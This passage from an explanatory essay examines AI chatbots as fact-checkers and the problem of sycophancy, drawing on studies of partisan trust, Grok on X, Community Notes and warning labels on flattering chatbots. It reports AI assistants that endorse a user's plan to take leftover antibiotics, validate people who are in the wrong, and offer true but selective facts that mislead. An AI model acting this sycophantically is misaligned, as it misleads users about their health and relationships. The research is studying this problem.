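People accepted corrections from a chatbot on the other political side almost as readily as from one on their own. For false headlines, the distance participants perceived between the chatbot's politics and their own made no detectable difference. For true headlines, trust rose slightly more with a chatbot that shared the participant's leaning, but the researchers call this difference negligible. Perceived politics mattered mainly when a true headline favoured the other party. Trust then rose less among participants who saw the chatbot as politically distant than among those who saw it as fairly close to the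 centre.

This is good news for the trust ratio, *r*, but people were almost as willing to believe the chatbot's mistakes. A wrong verdict lowered trust in a true headline by as much as a right one raised it. Based on the averages from the first experiment, a chatbot that is right 85% of the time would widen the gap in trust between true and false headlines by about 1.2 points, and one that is right 73% of the time by about 0.9. A chatbot that is right about true headlines less than 51% of the time would lower people's average trust in them. He and colleagues report that ChatGPT once fell below that level, labelling only 15% of true headlines as true in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023). The two newer chatbots managed between 80% and 91%.

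Some of the change in trust may reflect politeness or a wish to give the expected answer, because no group rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot. Participants also had to consult the chatbots, while real users can avoid them. When participants could choose between chatbots, 89% of liberals and 64% of conservatives picked the one that matched their politics.

Brand names could make people less receptive to AI fact-checks. In a survey experiment by Renault and colleagues with 1,592 Americans, AI fact-checks improved people's beliefs about as much as professional ones do in other studies. But Republicans and Democrats responded differently to fact-checks they knew came from Grok, though not to those they knew came from Perplexity. A reputation for partisanship may matter more than a slant that people have to infer from a list of news outlets.

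### Whether the misinformed ask

The man who plans to take leftover antibiotics is 80% sure they will work, so he has little reason to ask Grok. If he sees a post that supports his plan, he will probably believe it. A fact-checker that answers only when asked mostly helps people who already have doubts, and on X, half of those people doubted something that Grok rated true.

A reader probably won't see Grok's answer to someone else's question about a post. In the sample from spring 2025, the median Grok reply had 44 views and no likes. A displayed Community Note reaches far more people because it sits beneath the post. However, only 3.3% of the posts that people questioned in early 2026 had one. Weighted by likes, the share was 5.3%.

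Bobek and colleagues conclude that most people try Grok only once, because 77% of the users in their data appear only once. This probably overstates how many people stop after one try, since the sample contains only a small part of all requests and someone who appears once may have asked many times. Even regular use of Grok adds little to *h*, the honest share of the answers a person gets, if they ask most of their questions elsewhere. Someone who asks sycophantic assistants ten questions a week and Grok one a month gets about 2% of their answers from Grok.

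Public fact-checking also can't reach private conversations. The four assistants that endorsed the man's plan did so in private chats, where volunteers couldn't attach notes. He would need some reason to doubt their claims before he took them to a fact-checker himself.

### What a true-or-false verdict misses

A fact-checker can test only the claims people submit to it, so a factual sycophant would pass every check. If the man's assistant told him about a patient who recovered soon after starting antibiotics, Grok could correctly confirm the story, and that confirmation would make him more confident in a false conclusion.

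Community Notes can do better here, because a contributor can object to what a post leaves out. X displayed 171 notes on posts that Grok had judged true. An AI model classified 37% of these notes as leaving the central claim undisputed and instead objecting to the framing, adding missing context, pointing out that the claim was out of date or correcting a detail. A note on the patient's story could explain that colds usually clear up without treatment. If we counted only verdicts, such a disagreement could look like an error by either Grok or the note writers.

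Requiring agreement across differing views limits which topics benefit. After adjusting for popularity and other features, Bobek and colleagues found that the odds of a post getting a displayed note were about 29% lower if it concerned politics. Many questions, such as whether to forgive a friend, have no checkable answer. Sycophantic assistants can do harm on these questions too, so researchers have tried warning users about the assistant itself.

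### Warning labels on sycophantic chatbots

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, ran the main test of this idea. In the experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with a chatbot, as in Cheng and colleagues' live chat, but everyone had the version that endorsed their behaviour. One group saw no label. The others saw one of three banners above the chat throughout the conversation:

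- The basic label read "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- The sycophancy label identified the chatbot as AI and added: "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- The impact label added to this a warning that such behaviour can harm people's relationships and well-being.

The next table shows each label's effect in standard deviations, compared with no label. An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.

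| Outcome | Basic | Sycophancy | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | Under 0.08 either way | −0.18* | −0.16* |
| Trust in its performance | Under 0.08 either way | −0.11* | −0.11* |
| Perceived objectivity | Under 0.08 either way | −0.11* | −0.11* |
| Intention to use it again | Under 0.08 either way | −0.15* | −0.11* |
| Feeling in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

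The basic label, which recent legislative proposals favour, had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. The two warnings about sycophancy made people trust the chatbot slightly less, but didn't reliably change how right they felt they were or how willing they were to make amends.

The evidence for "no influence" is weaker than the title suggests. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would be large enough to matter. For people's feeling of being in the right, the 95% confidence intervals extend to −0.19 for the sycophancy label and −0.20 for the impact label, so either label could have had an effect large enough to matter. The results do rule out an effect that large from the impact label on people's willingness to repair the relationship. Even the largest effects consistent with the data would be small compared with the difference of about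 one point on a seven-point scale that Cheng and colleagues found between endorsing and disapproving chatbots.

Labels on news work much better than warnings about sycophancy. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) describes a study of more than 14,000 Americans by Martel and Rand, in which fact-checkers' labels reduced belief in false headlines by nearly 28%. The labels reduced sharing even among people who distrusted fact-checkers. They probably work better because they identify a specific claim as false. With a sycophancy warning, users learn only that the chatbot would have agreed with them anyway, so they have less reason to feel they are in the right but no new reason to think they are in the wrong.

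Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may also work through feelings that a warning doesn't change. People who saw the labels felt just as understood, validated and cared for as those who didn't. Some may also have assumed the warning applied to other people, as people often do with biases.

The experiment shows again that stated trust is a poor guide to the trust ratio. The labels made people say they trusted the sycophantic chatbot less, but its answers seem to have moved their beliefs almost as far as they did without labels. Labels did help in the experiment by Kasprova and colleagues, where AI agents learned which of their peers were sycophantic, but those agents also saw answers from less sycophantic peers. People in the warning-label experiment had no second opinion. The labels also made them less inclined to return to the chatbot, which could matter more than the labels'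 failure to change their minds if people who leave a labelled chatbot take their next question to an honest one.
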